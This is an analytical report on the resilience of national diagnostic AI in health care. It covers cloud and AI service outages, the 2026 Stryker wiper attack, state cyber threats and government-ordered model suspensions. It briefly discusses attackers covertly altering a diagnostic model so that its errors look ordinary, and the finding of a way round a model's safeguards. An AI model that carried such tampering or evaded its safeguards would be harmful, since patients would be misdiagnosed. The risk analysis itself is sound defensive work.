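The 21.8% is a share of services, not of hospitals, and the study does not give the number of hospitals that lost a patient-facing service. Some of the losses would have stopped a diagnostic AI from working. At some hospitals, the outage affected the archive that stores scans, which an AI that reads scans needs to get its images.

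Of the hospitals that the address check flagged, 58.1% recovered within six hours and 7.8% were down for more than 48. (The paper gives these as numbers of services, but the percentages only work out if the total is the 553 flagged hospitals.) The median downtime for record-system connections was 5.1 hours. The checks were two and a half hours apart, so any single figure could be off by a couple of hours.

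The scans cannot detect equipment behind a firewall and have trouble with cloud services. They also might not have detected the problem at a hospital like ECU, whose records stayed online while the workstations crashed. When a hospital does not respond, a scan cannot show that it was running Falcon or that its staff had no way around the problem. Nearly all the data came from hospitals that use one brand of record system, Epic, so the 34% may not hold for the rest of the country. The study did not measure effects on patients, and nobody has produced a count of harm from the CrowdStrike outage comparable to the NHS's figures for the London attack.

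Tully and colleagues also note that, as far as they know, no American agency or company can track the state of hospitals' systems nationwide during an outage. A health ministry whose only diagnostic AI failed would have the same difficulty finding out which hospitals were coping.

### A fault in Virginia and hospitals in London

On 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had a failure in its data centres in Northern Virginia. Several NHS trusts seem to have lost systems as a result, although they had bought those systems from other companies. Hospitals affected by the CrowdStrike update, by contrast, had chosen to install Falcon. The times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* correspond to 7:48 am to 10:20 pm in Britain, which covered the whole working day.

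Programs in AWS's Virginia data centres store information in a database service called DynamoDB, which they find through the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses. The failure began when a hidden defect in the software that automatically maintains AWS's entries in that system stopped programs from looking up DynamoDB's address (InfoQ, 2025). Other AWS services that depend on DynamoDB also failed, including the one that starts up new rented computers. DynamoDB's own errors lasted just under three hours, but the equipment that spreads traffic among computers had connection errors until the afternoon, Virginia time.

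Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025) reported that at least ten NHS sites were believed to have lost systems and gone back to paper. Those sites had bought their record systems from Oracle, which had acquired the systems when it bought Cerner and was still running some of them on AWS while it moved them to its own data centres. A hospital manager who had read the Oracle contract carefully might still not have known that the hospital depended on AWS.

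The evidence for this episode is thinner than for CrowdStrike. The count of ten comes from one unnamed digital chief at a trust, who also thought Oracle might not be the whole explanation. Only one trust, Central and North West London, confirmed a problem, and NHS England said national services were unaffected. Lewisham and Greenwich, another of the trusts named, had stayed out of the Synnovis contract. If the report is right, the trust was still affected by another shared supplier, one that was much harder to see.

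System C, a British company whose software has more than 700,000 users in health and social care, confirmed that the outage had affected some of its services. It also lost the website where customers report faults, because the site ran on a product from Atlassian, which the outage had also hit.

MedCity News' *The Blast Radius Problem* reports that, in the United States, Tufts Medicine had delays in processing laboratory results and Westchester Medical Center lost the call centre and scheduling systems for its physician practices. These harms were modest, but the hospitals could do nothing to shorten them. Amelia Hoyt, chief information officer at Michael Garron Hospital in Toronto, told Solomon that a local IT team has no control over the problem when AWS is down. After CrowdStrike's update, by contrast, ECU's technicians could at least go to the broken machines in person.

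### Outages of AI services

Chatbots and the models behind them fail more often than hospitals want. Ookla, which measures internet services, used its site Downdetector to count the days on which users reported far more faults than normal. The combined count for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from 6 days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

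That increase probably overstates how much reliability worsened. A day counted if reports exceeded ten times the service's own median, and the same fault produces more reports as a service gains users. Claude was growing fast, and its daily reports tripled between February and March 2026.

The suppliers' own records are a better guide to lost hours. According to the Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported that customers' programs could reach Claude about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, which means they lost roughly 20 hours. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT was 99.64% in a later 90-day period, a loss of nearly 8 hours. In the worked example's country, which has a million readings a year, 99.05% availability would leave about 9,500 of them waiting for the system to come back.

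Some of these failures, like the CrowdStrike outage, were caused by software meant to protect or monitor the systems that failed. In December 2024 OpenAI installed new monitoring software across its data centres. The software made every machine in each group of computers send demanding requests to the programs that manage the group, and those programs failed under the load. Almost all of OpenAI's services were down for four hours. Willison summarises the company's account in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

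Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Claude and Grok began returning errors within minutes of each other, shortly before 6:30 am Pacific time, and ChatGPT followed at about 7:43. Claude recovered after just under three hours. Grok, made by SpaceX's AI division, was down for three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

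The companies have only partly explained the outages. SpaceX said its data centre in Memphis had failed, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem. OpenAI said a routing error had kept some users out of ChatGPT for about half an hour, and later recorded another period of errors. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that no public information confirms a common cause.

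The Claude and Grok outages, though, likely had a shared cause. According to SpaceX's stock market prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity in two of SpaceX's data centre complexes. One of them, Colossus, is in Memphis. Anthropic also rents capacity from Amazon and Google, but neither reported trouble that morning, and Anthropic is among the partners SpaceX most likely meant in its apology.

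The ChatGPT outage is harder to explain. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions a theory among users that people shut out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The delay of more than an hour is consistent with this theory, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention extra traffic, and the timing could be a coincidence.

### When separate suppliers are not independent

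Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division compete for the same customers, but if a hospital had paid for Claude and kept Grok in reserve, neither would have worked on 3 September. These are common-cause failures, and the shared cause can occur at several levels.

| Outage | What the affected products shared | What failed together | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | an update channel | workstations, scan archives and record systems at hundreds of hospitals | about 5 hours at a typical hospital, over 48 at some |
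| October 2025 | a cloud company | hospital records, laboratory results, scheduling and a supplier's help site | 14.5 hours |
| September 2026 | probably a data centre | Claude and Grok | about 3 to 3.5 hours |
| September 2026 | an underlying model | ChatGPT and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models | about half an hour, with more errors later |

The last row draws on a notice to staff and students at Duke University. That notice, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), listed ChatGPT, Codex and "other applications and services that rely on OpenAI models" as affected. Users of those other applications might never have dealt with OpenAI.

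Two diagnostic AIs are independent only if they share no cloud, update channel or underlying model. Different models can still fail together if they run in the same data centre, and a doctor whose only workstation has crashed loses access to both models wherever they run. A reserve system that shares a weakness with the main one protects much less than its own reliability record indicates.

Whether or not the overload theory is true of ChatGPT, it describes another way for separate systems to fail together. In the earlier example, one system handles 65% of readings and seven others handle 5% each. If the large system failed and its users all turned to one of the small ones, that system would face 14 times its normal load. It could then fail within the hour, even if it shared no components with the large system.

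### Which patients cannot wait a few hours

London's laboratories took months to recover, but most of these outages lasted less than a day. For many diagnoses, a delay of that length makes no difference. Women are usually invited for a screening mammogram every one to three years, so a reading that arrives a day late does no medical harm. The hospital keeps the image and runs it through the AI when the service returns.

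Stroke is at the other extreme. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug, but usually only within four and a half hours of the first symptoms, and they need a brain scan first to rule out a bleed, which the drug would make worse. A patient who arrives two hours after the first symptoms has two and a half hours left, about half the median downtime of 5.1 hours in Tully and colleagues' record-system data.

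The effect on that patient depends on which systems have failed. If only the AI is down, a doctor who is used to reading brain scans can look at the images and decide within minutes. A small hospital at night may have no such doctor and may have come to rely on the software's alert. If the scan archive or the workstations are also down, even an expert may have trouble viewing the images.

The country in the worked example makes about 114 readings an hour on average. An outage of 5.1 hours would delay about 580 readings, and one as long as the AWS failure would delay about 1,660. Both numbers are small compared with the 50,000 readings that the hidden fault spoiled in that example. If one reading in fifty were as urgent as a stroke scan, the shorter outage would put about 12 patients at risk and the longer one about 33. Hospitals know in advance which patients an outage would endanger, so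 they can keep someone on duty who can read brain scans without AI.

Hospital staff do not know how long an outage will last. A digital chief told Digital Health News that staff can plan for an hour of downtime but not for an outage of unknown length. A doctor with a stroke patient has to decide at once whether to wait for the system or send the patient elsewhere. If every hospital in the country uses the same AI, a transfer helps only when the other hospital has a doctor who can read the scan without it.

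## The 2026 attack on Stryker and what states do to hospitals

The gang that locked Synnovis's computers demanded money, and the CrowdStrike and AWS failures were accidents. On 11 March 2026, hackers whom the US government ties to Iran's intelligence ministry attacked Stryker, an American company that makes surgical implants, hospital beds and defibrillators. They erased tens of thousands of its computers and stopped its manufacturing and shipping for weeks, which delayed some surgeries. Investigators found no sign that the hackers had entered any hospital's systems.

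### How the attackers erased the computers

Stryker managed its staff's laptops and phones with Microsoft Intune, which lets an IT department install software, enforce rules and erase lost devices remotely. In a letter to customers, Stryker (2026) confirmed that the attackers had used Intune to wipe laptops, phones and virtual servers. Miller-Osborn (2026), writing for the security company Dataminr in *Cyber Intel Brief*, points out that they needed only an administrator's access, not a newly discovered software flaw. Stryker does not explain in its public notices how the attackers got that access.

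Stryker said at first that it had found no malware. On 23 March, twelve days after the attack, it corrected this in its *Customer Updates* (2026), saying that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity, but that the file could not spread to other machines.

The supplier of a diagnostic AI also has accounts with wide powers, and an attacker who took over one of them could send every hospital an altered model disguised as a genuine update.

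Stryker's medical products kept working because they did not depend on the company's office network. Its defibrillators and beds run independently, and its cloud services for hospitals ran on Amazon's and Google's computers. The separation was incomplete because one of its hospital apps checked users' identities through a Microsoft service, but Stryker says the attack did not reach that component.

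### What Handala claimed and what Stryker confirmed

A group called Handala claimed responsibility the same day. Krebs on Security (2026) reported its claims. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, later gave investors a partial count of the damage, according to MedTech Dive.

| | Handala's claim | What Stryker and others reported |
|---|---|---|
| Devices erased | more than 200,000 systems, servers and phones | 40,000 laptops, with no total for phones and servers |
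| Offices shut | in 79 countries | Stryker's website listed staff in 61 countries; more than 5,000 workers in Ireland went home |
| Data stolen | tens of terabytes | Handala published some files; Stryker gave no amount |

The claim about offices can hardly be right if Stryker has staff in only 61 countries. The figure of 200,000 devices would mean three to four for each of its 56,000 employees, which is possible if it includes virtual servers. In Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks* (2026), Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar warned that such groups often exaggerate for psychological effect. Miller-Osborn and several news reports have nonetheless repeated the 200,000 figure as fact.

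### Heart tracings and delayed operations

When paramedics suspect a heart attack, they record the heart's electrical activity. A Stryker system called LIFENET sends the recording to the hospital so that staff can prepare before the ambulance arrives. On the day of the cyberattack, Maryland's emergency medical agency told hospitals that LIFENET was "non-functional in most parts of the state", according to Lyngaas's *Pro-Iran hackers claim cyberattack on major US medical device maker*. The agency told ambulance crews to consult the hospital by radio instead.

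Stryker says that LIFENET worked throughout and that some ambulance services paused it as a precaution. Both accounts could be true, because a hospital that cuts its connection receives no tracings even if LIFENET is working. In court papers quoted in The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence*, prosecutors wrote that some hospitals had suspended their connections to Stryker for fear that the attack would reach them.

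The effect on patients is also disputed. The Maryland agency's spokesman said there was none, since paramedics routinely describe tracings aloud. Prosecutors wrote that the disruption "in some cases interfered with the delivery of emergency medical care". The prosecutors had reason to stress the harm, while Stryker and the agency had reason to play it down. None of these accounts describes a specific patient who was harmed.

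Hospitals would face the same choice if someone attacked the supplier of a national diagnostic AI. They might disconnect the AI long before anyone could tell whether the model had changed, so an attack on the supplier's office computers could stop diagnosis across the country. A convincing false claim of tampering might do the same. Handala inflated its figures, which suggests that such a group would be willing to make one.

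The attack most clearly disrupted operations that needed personalised implants, which Stryker makes to fit one patient and a hospital cannot replace from its stock. Stryker acknowledged that hospitals had rescheduled some of these operations in the week of 16 March because of shipping delays, as Cyber Daily's *Surgeries delayed as a result of Stryker cyber attack* (2026) also reported. Lobo said the company had lost some procedures, but gave no number. Stryker did not restore its own operations until the first week of April, and its sales grew 2.6% that quarter, compared with at least 10% in every quarter of 2025.

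An employee of a large university medical system told Krebs on Security that "pretty much every hospital" in the US that performs surgery uses Stryker's supplies. But on the first day, the American Hospital Association knew of no direct disruption to hospitals. Hospitals can use stored supplies for a while after a manufacturer stops delivering them, whereas doctors lose the help of a diagnostic AI that runs in a distant data centre as soon as it fails.

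### How sure the attribution is

Handala appeared in late 2023 and presents itself as a group of pro-Palestinian activists. Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026) describes it as one of several names used by a single hacking unit affiliated with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The unit has also operated as Karma against Israel and as Homeland Justice against Albania. Another security company, Palo Alto Networks, reached the same conclusion about Handala.

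Blaming Iran for the attack requires two links, the first of which is between Handala and the attack. Handala's logo appeared on Stryker's login pages that day, and the group later published files from the company. Someone falsely claiming credit would have struggled to do either.

The second link is between Handala and the ministry. On 19 March the Justice Department announced that it had seized four web addresses, two of them Handala's, and said the ministry controlled them. The FBI had linked the four sites through shared pages for leaked data, Iranian internet addresses, and their use in the same routine of destroying a victim's systems and publishing its data under an activist's name. The FBI's affidavit does not name Stryker, but Cybersecurity Dive notes that the details match.

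Miller-Osborn is highly confident of the link to the ministry and calls it "confirmed", on the grounds that the seizure is a legal finding. That overstates what a seizure warrant establishes. Investigators must show a judge probable cause, which is well short of proof at trial, and nobody argues the other side. The United States was also at war with Iran at the time. The attribution is still strong, because security companies had linked Handala to the ministry before the attack. Miller-Osborn is much less confident in reports that a particular Iranian official commanded the unit, which rest on one Telegram post and secondary accounts.

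Attackers can also plant evidence to implicate someone else. In 2018 Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software they had built to resemble North Korea's. Analysts detected the forgery, but they might have missed a more careful one.

In August 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Iranian hackers, but not in response to the Stryker attack. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* describes a different group that works for the same ministry as Stryker's attackers. Since late 2023, three of its members have stolen data from American companies and institutions, including some in health care. The announcement's account of the hackers mentions neither Handala nor Stryker. Prosecutors had charged four of the five a week earlier, according to Defense One's *Treasury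 sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (2026).

Treasury also says that these hackers sometimes put their own profit ahead of the ministry's work, and that two of them robbed an Iranian telecommunications company. Governments therefore do not always order the attacks carried out by people who work for them.

### Earlier attacks by states

Two state attacks in 2017 disrupted hospitals that the attackers had probably not chosen. WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between Windows computers, began on 12 May. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. England's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the country's 236 NHS trusts and estimated that they cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The infected machines included 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment. The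 American and British governments blamed North Korea, which denied it. WannaCry infected any vulnerable machine it could reach, so it almost certainly hit health care by accident.

NotPetya, which began on 27 June 2017, was aimed at Ukraine. Russian military hackers broke into the company behind a Ukrainian accounting program and hid destructive software in an update. The software then spread through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost the use of its radiology, cardiology and surgery computers for about a week, according to the 2020 American indictment of six Russian officers. Russia denied responsibility. The harm to Heritage Valley was accidental too, but the method matters for diagnostic AI because the attack reached the Ukrainian customers in a genuine update from a supplier they trusted.

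American officials took about seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry and nearly eight to blame Russia for NotPetya. They linked the Stryker attack to Iran in eight days, partly because the attackers had claimed credit.

North Korea later attacked hospitals on purpose. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Application for Seizure Warrants* describes how, in May 2021, ransomware called Maui cut a medical provider in Kansas off from its server for X-rays and other scans. American officials attributed Maui to North Korean government hackers, who used it to extort money from hospitals. An AI that reads scans would have had no images to work on, as at some hospitals during the CrowdStrike outage.

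### Drones and data centres

States can also stop software by damaging the data centres that run it. On 1 March 2026, ten days before the Stryker attack, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to equipment. Water from firefighting caused further damage, according to AWS updates quoted by DefenseScoop, and AWS urged affected customers to activate their disaster recovery plans.

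AWS customers lost services, but the effect on AI is less clear. The US military runs a version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS and did not disclose whether the strikes had affected the model. The case shows that war can damage the buildings AI services depend on, but not that these strikes stopped any particular AI service.

Cloud companies guard against losing one building by keeping copies in others nearby. This works well against a fire, but less well against an enemy who can hit two buildings in one country on the same morning. A health ministry that fears war would want a copy of its diagnostic AI much further away, or one small enough to run on a hospital's own computers.

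Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting enemy military and intelligence work. A hospital that rents space in such a building shares the risk of attack, and it usually cannot find out who the other customers are.

### What a state might want

A state that attacks health care could have several aims, and each would lead to a different kind of attack on a diagnostic AI.

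| Aim | Likely attack on a national diagnostic AI | Public evidence from health care |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | an open outage, with someone claiming credit | documented (Stryker) |
| Money | a locked system and a ransom demand | documented (North Korea's Maui) |
| Spying | theft of patients' records | documented |
| Coercion of a government | a threat to stop diagnosis | feared |
| Preparation for a later crisis | hidden access that the attacker leaves unused | feared; documented in other sectors |
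| Quiet harm | wrong answers that look like ordinary errors | feared |

Handala called the Stryker attack retaliation for an American missile strike on an Iranian school on 28 February, which killed at least 175 people, most of them children. It also cited "ongoing cyber assaults" on Iran and its allies, according to the Justice Department. The group called Stryker "Zionist-rooted", which may refer to the company's purchase of an Israeli firm in 2019. Handala deliberately attacked a medical company, but perhaps mainly because Stryker was a large American target that the group could get into. Palo Alto's researchers had described Handala's recent work as opportunistic and "quick and dirty".

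Spying is the most familiar aim. In 2018 hackers took the records of 1.5 million patients from Singapore's largest health group and repeatedly looked for the prime minister's prescriptions. Singapore's government said the attack resembled the work of state-linked groups but did not name a country. A diagnostic AI that most of a country's doctors use would hold similar information about nearly everyone, including ministers and generals.

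Hackers who break into a network to spy can later use the same access to attack it. According to AttackIQ, a security company, Iranian espionage groups pass their access to other groups, which then destroy the networks. Iranian hackers had been inside the Albanian government's networks for more than a year before they knocked some of its services offline in 2022. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to energy, water, transport and communications networks for use in a crisis, which China denies. No comparable case from health care is public, but a hospital that discovers an intruder usually cannot tell whether the intruder came to read records or to prepare an attack.

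To coerce a government, an attacker would have to make a demand and convince the government that the outage would continue until it gave in. Criminals do this to hospitals for money, but there is no publicly known case of a state hacking a health service to change another government's policy. A state with legal power over the supplier might not need to hack anything, since it could order the supplier to cut off the service.

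Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is a close precedent for covert manipulation of a diagnostic AI. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. Researchers have corrupted medical models in experiments, but the attack on Stryker does not show whether Iran could do so. Erasing computers takes an administrator's password, but changing a model's answers without doctors or testers noticing would also take medical knowledge, skill with the model and probably months of testing.

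### What restrains states

The Geneva Conventions require parties to an armed conflict to respect and protect hospitals, and the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that this applies to cyberattacks. Stryker is a manufacturer, so it probably has only the weaker protection the law gives civilian property in general. Lawyers also disagree about whether erasing data counts as an attack. United Nations members have agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but the agreement is not binding.

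Retaliation did little to stop Handala. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran when the group attacked Stryker, so the threat of further punishment cannot have added much deterrence. The group's website was working again a day after the United States seized its domains, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026). Israeli officials said that airstrikes had killed several of its leaders, yet the group continued to operate. In December, months after the sanctions, other reports, including Stephen N R's *From FBI chief to US jails*, described Iranian-linked attacks on American jails. Retaliation might work better in peacetime, when a government has more to lose.

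Law and retaliation both depend on identifying the attacker, which makes them weaker against covert manipulation. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a victim is certain to notice an open attack and has a 90% chance of identifying the state behind it. If the victim has only a 30% chance of discovering a hidden change, and then a 50% chance of identifying who made it, the attacker's chance of exposure is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. The threatened punishment would have to be six times as severe to deter the hidden attack equally well. For a diagnostic AI, the chance of discovery could be below 30%, because a missed tumour looks like an ordinary mistake.

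Secrecy also has disadvantages for the attacker. PBS describes the attacks by pro-Iranian hackers as frequent but mostly low in impact, and designed to boost morale among Iran's supporters. A hidden attack cannot boost morale or coerce a government, because neither the supporters nor the government would know about it. If the victim discovered that a foreign state had been killing patients through false diagnoses, its response could be far harsher than sanctions. For most purposes, a state with secret access to a diagnostic AI would gain more by stealing records or saving the access for a crisis than by harming patients at random. An attack on one important patient is the exception, because a single wrong answer could be enough and would be very hard to detect.

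States also have reason to fear that an attack will spread to their own side. WannaCry infected many computers in Russia and China, and NotPetya hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. This fear might give some protection to a diagnostic AI used worldwide, since a hostile state that corrupted it could harm its own citizens and allies, but it would not protect a system that only one country uses.

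## When a supplier or its government withdraws the service

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to end foreigners' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It complied by disabling both models for every customer that day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order cited national security without giving details, and the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding was too minor to justify the order.

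The order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that American customers lost the models too because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July, after about 19 days. Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, which kept working. If the country in the worked example had relied on Fable 5 alone, about 52,000 readings would have been due during the outage, slightly more than the hidden fault spoiled.

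### Other ways to lose a service

Export rules like the one behind this order control what may go to foreigners. Sanctions forbid companies from dealing with a named person, organisation or country. A medical regulator can also order a supplier to withdraw a diagnostic AI that misses tumours. This protects patients from the faulty model, but hospitals still lose the service.

Courts can block a product for reasons unrelated to safety. In January 2024 Apple removed blood-oxygen readings from new watches sold in the United States after losing a patent case, though watches already sold kept the feature. A supplier might also suspend a hospital's account during a dispute over prices or the use of patients' data.

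Suppliers also withdraw services under their own rules. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for Israel's defence ministry after reviewing whether the ministry had broken the company's ban on mass surveillance of civilians. The closest example in medicine is OpenEvidence's withdrawal from the EU and the UK.

The two best-documented cases of 2025 involved an international prosecutor's email and an oil refiner's office software, rather than health care.

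### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. A few months earlier, the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan, who then lost his Microsoft email account.

Sources disagree about who disconnected Khan's email address. Quell (2025), in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled the address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" and had never suspended its services to the court. Both accounts could be true, since a company can cut off one user and keep serving the institution.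 Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* instead reports that Microsoft said the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.

In June 2025, Microsoft told The New York Times that it had consulted the court about the suspension (Satariano and Smialek, 2025). Eight months later, one of its executives, Hugh Milward, told a committee of British MPs that the decision was the court's, "not Microsoft's" (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). Microsoft then apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The correction returned to Microsoft's 2025 wording, which leaves open who disconnected Khan.

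Nobody disputes that Khan lost the account after the sanctions, or that the rest of the court kept Microsoft's services. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative, OpenDesk, according to a Handelsblatt report reproduced in *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. For a hospital, it may matter little who closes an account. If the United States imposed sanctions on a hospital's director, the supplier might close the director's account to obey the law, or the hospital might close it first to protect everyone else's.

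### An Indian refiner under European sanctions

Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, holds 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara, and Microsoft suspended its services to the whole company.

Nayara's staff lost their email and Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages, and the company turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, as a stopgap (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, although it had fully paid for its licences (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension, and that Microsoft was relying on its own reading of the European rules.

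Nayara sued for breach of contract. On 28 July the Delhi High Court issued a notice to Microsoft, which restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so no judge ruled on whether Microsoft had the right to suspend the services. According to WorldECR (2025), the court allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred.

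The harm is easy to overstate. Nayara cut production at its refinery around this time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Nayara's own statements suited its interests at the time. While suing, it warned of consequences for India's energy supply. After its services were restored, it said that business had continued without disruption and its data were intact (The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* (2025)).

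A hospital cannot replace a diagnostic AI as easily as a refinery can switch to temporary email for some days. The case also involved a Russian shareholder, European sanctions, an American supplier and an Indian customer, so a health ministry that checks only the laws of its supplier's home country would miss this kind of risk.

Hospitals might be less likely to lose service than a refinery. Sanctions usually have exceptions for medicines and medical devices, and few suppliers would want the public to blame them for switching off a cancer detector. But an exception helps only if the supplier's lawyers are sure that it applies. A general-purpose model that doctors use for diagnosis may not count as a medical device. Anthropic mentions no exception for hospitals in its account of the Fable 5 order.

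### Australia's "hostage to geopolitics" warning

In July 2026 Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics at Macquarie University in Sydney, warned that Australia could become a "hostage to geopolitics" if it built its health services on AI it did not control. He was launching the third policy roadmap of the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, which he founded. According to The Medical Republic's *Australia risks becoming ‘hostage to geopolitics’ over healthcare AI*, he compared the danger to the first year of the covid pandemic, when Australia could not make its own vaccines and had trouble getting them. If an international dispute cut off the models behind the country's online health services, he asked, would there be a backup, "and how good is that backup?"

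The roadmap *Don't Walk. Run* (Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of more than 96 organisations and on focus groups and interviews with 38 people from 20 professional bodies and government agencies. These consultations are good evidence of what Australian health organisations consider urgent, but not of how likely a cut-off is or how many patients it would harm. That part of the warning rests on the vaccine comparison and Coiera's judgment. The Alliance also has an interest in the outcome, since the roadmap calls for more public money for research and companies in its field.

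Coiera and colleagues recommend that Australia build enough of its own expertise and infrastructure to rely less on foreign suppliers. The federal government would support a locally controlled generative AI service, which private companies might develop. Hospitals could adjust models to local patients, and institutions could train models together without pooling raw patient records. Coiera and colleagues also want guidance for cases where foreign law gives another country access to Australian patients' data.

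Coiera suggested adapting an open model, or making agreements with international companies that would keep their technology in Australia and under Australian control. So the Alliance is not necessarily asking for a frontier model built from scratch, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The roadmap acknowledges that foreign suppliers can develop technology faster and on a larger scale.

The Fable 5 order had caused similar alarm a month earlier. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Europeans were calling it a "wake-up call". *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (The Straits Times, 2026) published a warning that the stakes would be higher in health care than for a bank's customers.

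### A hospital model built for privacy

Some European hospital staff have already replaced American AI, though to protect patients' data rather than to prepare for a withdrawal of service. *The Eurostack of digital health cybersecurity* (Brightwell, Carboni and Halpern, 2026) reports interviews with eight people who work on the security of digital health in Italy, Portugal, Switzerland and Germany. One said that doctors had begun putting patients' data into ChatGPT, so the IT team blocked it on the network and built a language model that runs on the organisation's own computers.

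The team concedes that its model is not as good as ChatGPT or Gemini. It accepted weaker performance to protect patients' privacy, not because it expected the United States to cut off ChatGPT, but the model would still work if that happened. The study doesn't measure how much less accurate the model's answers are.

Other interviewees worried about dependence itself. One said that sovereignty "has a cost" and that a large provider would be cheaper. Another described installing a server at a client's site, which meant paying for electricity, maintenance and monitoring. Replacing the AI model would also leave many other components under foreign control, including operating systems, databases and chips. Brightwell and colleagues recruited the eight interviewees through their own professional networks and present the interviews as a snapshot, so the study cannot show how common these views are.

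The "Eurostack" in the title is a campaign for European alternatives at every level, from chips to AI models. One of its advocates, the economist Francesca Bria, wrote in 2025 that a single order from Washington "could cut access to critical systems running our industries, hospitals and elections". The Fable 5 order made it more plausible that a single order could cut access. Brightwell and colleagues cite critics who reply that Europe has started too late, or that large technology companies will sell their own products under the label of sovereignty. Brightwell and colleagues add that Europe could end up with an oligarchy of its own, leaving hospitals just as dependent on a few suppliers.

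### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Accuracy | Money | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic model | probably below the best foreign models | very high for a general model, much lower for one type of scan | beyond the reach of foreign orders, but perhaps less well defended |
| Downloaded model | somewhat behind the best, and ageing without updates | computers and engineers to run it | no supplier can switch it off, but none can recall it either |
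| Contract that guarantees notice | no loss | legal costs and probably a higher price | little help against an immediate government order |
| Copy held by a third party | no loss if the copy is current | a custodian and computers on standby | another place from which to steal the model |

After the Fable 5 order, some Indians proposed a fund of $5 billion a year for domestic AI, while others wanted to build on open models, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). The proposed fund was for AI in general. A program that only reads mammograms costs far less to develop, so a country could reasonably make its own even if it could never match the best general-purpose model.

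Using a less accurate domestic model to avoid a cut-off can do more harm than the cut-off itself. Suppose, using invented rates, that a foreign model misreads 5% of cases, a domestic one 7%, and doctors without AI 15%. In the worked example's country, using the domestic model all year would lead to 20,000 more wrong readings than using the foreign one. Each day without the foreign model would add about 274 wrong readings, because doctors would have to work alone. The foreign model would have to be unavailable for more than 73 days a year before the domestic one resulted in fewer wrong readings. This favours using the foreign model and keeping the domestic one in reserve. The threshold would be lower if doctors could not complete all the readings alone.

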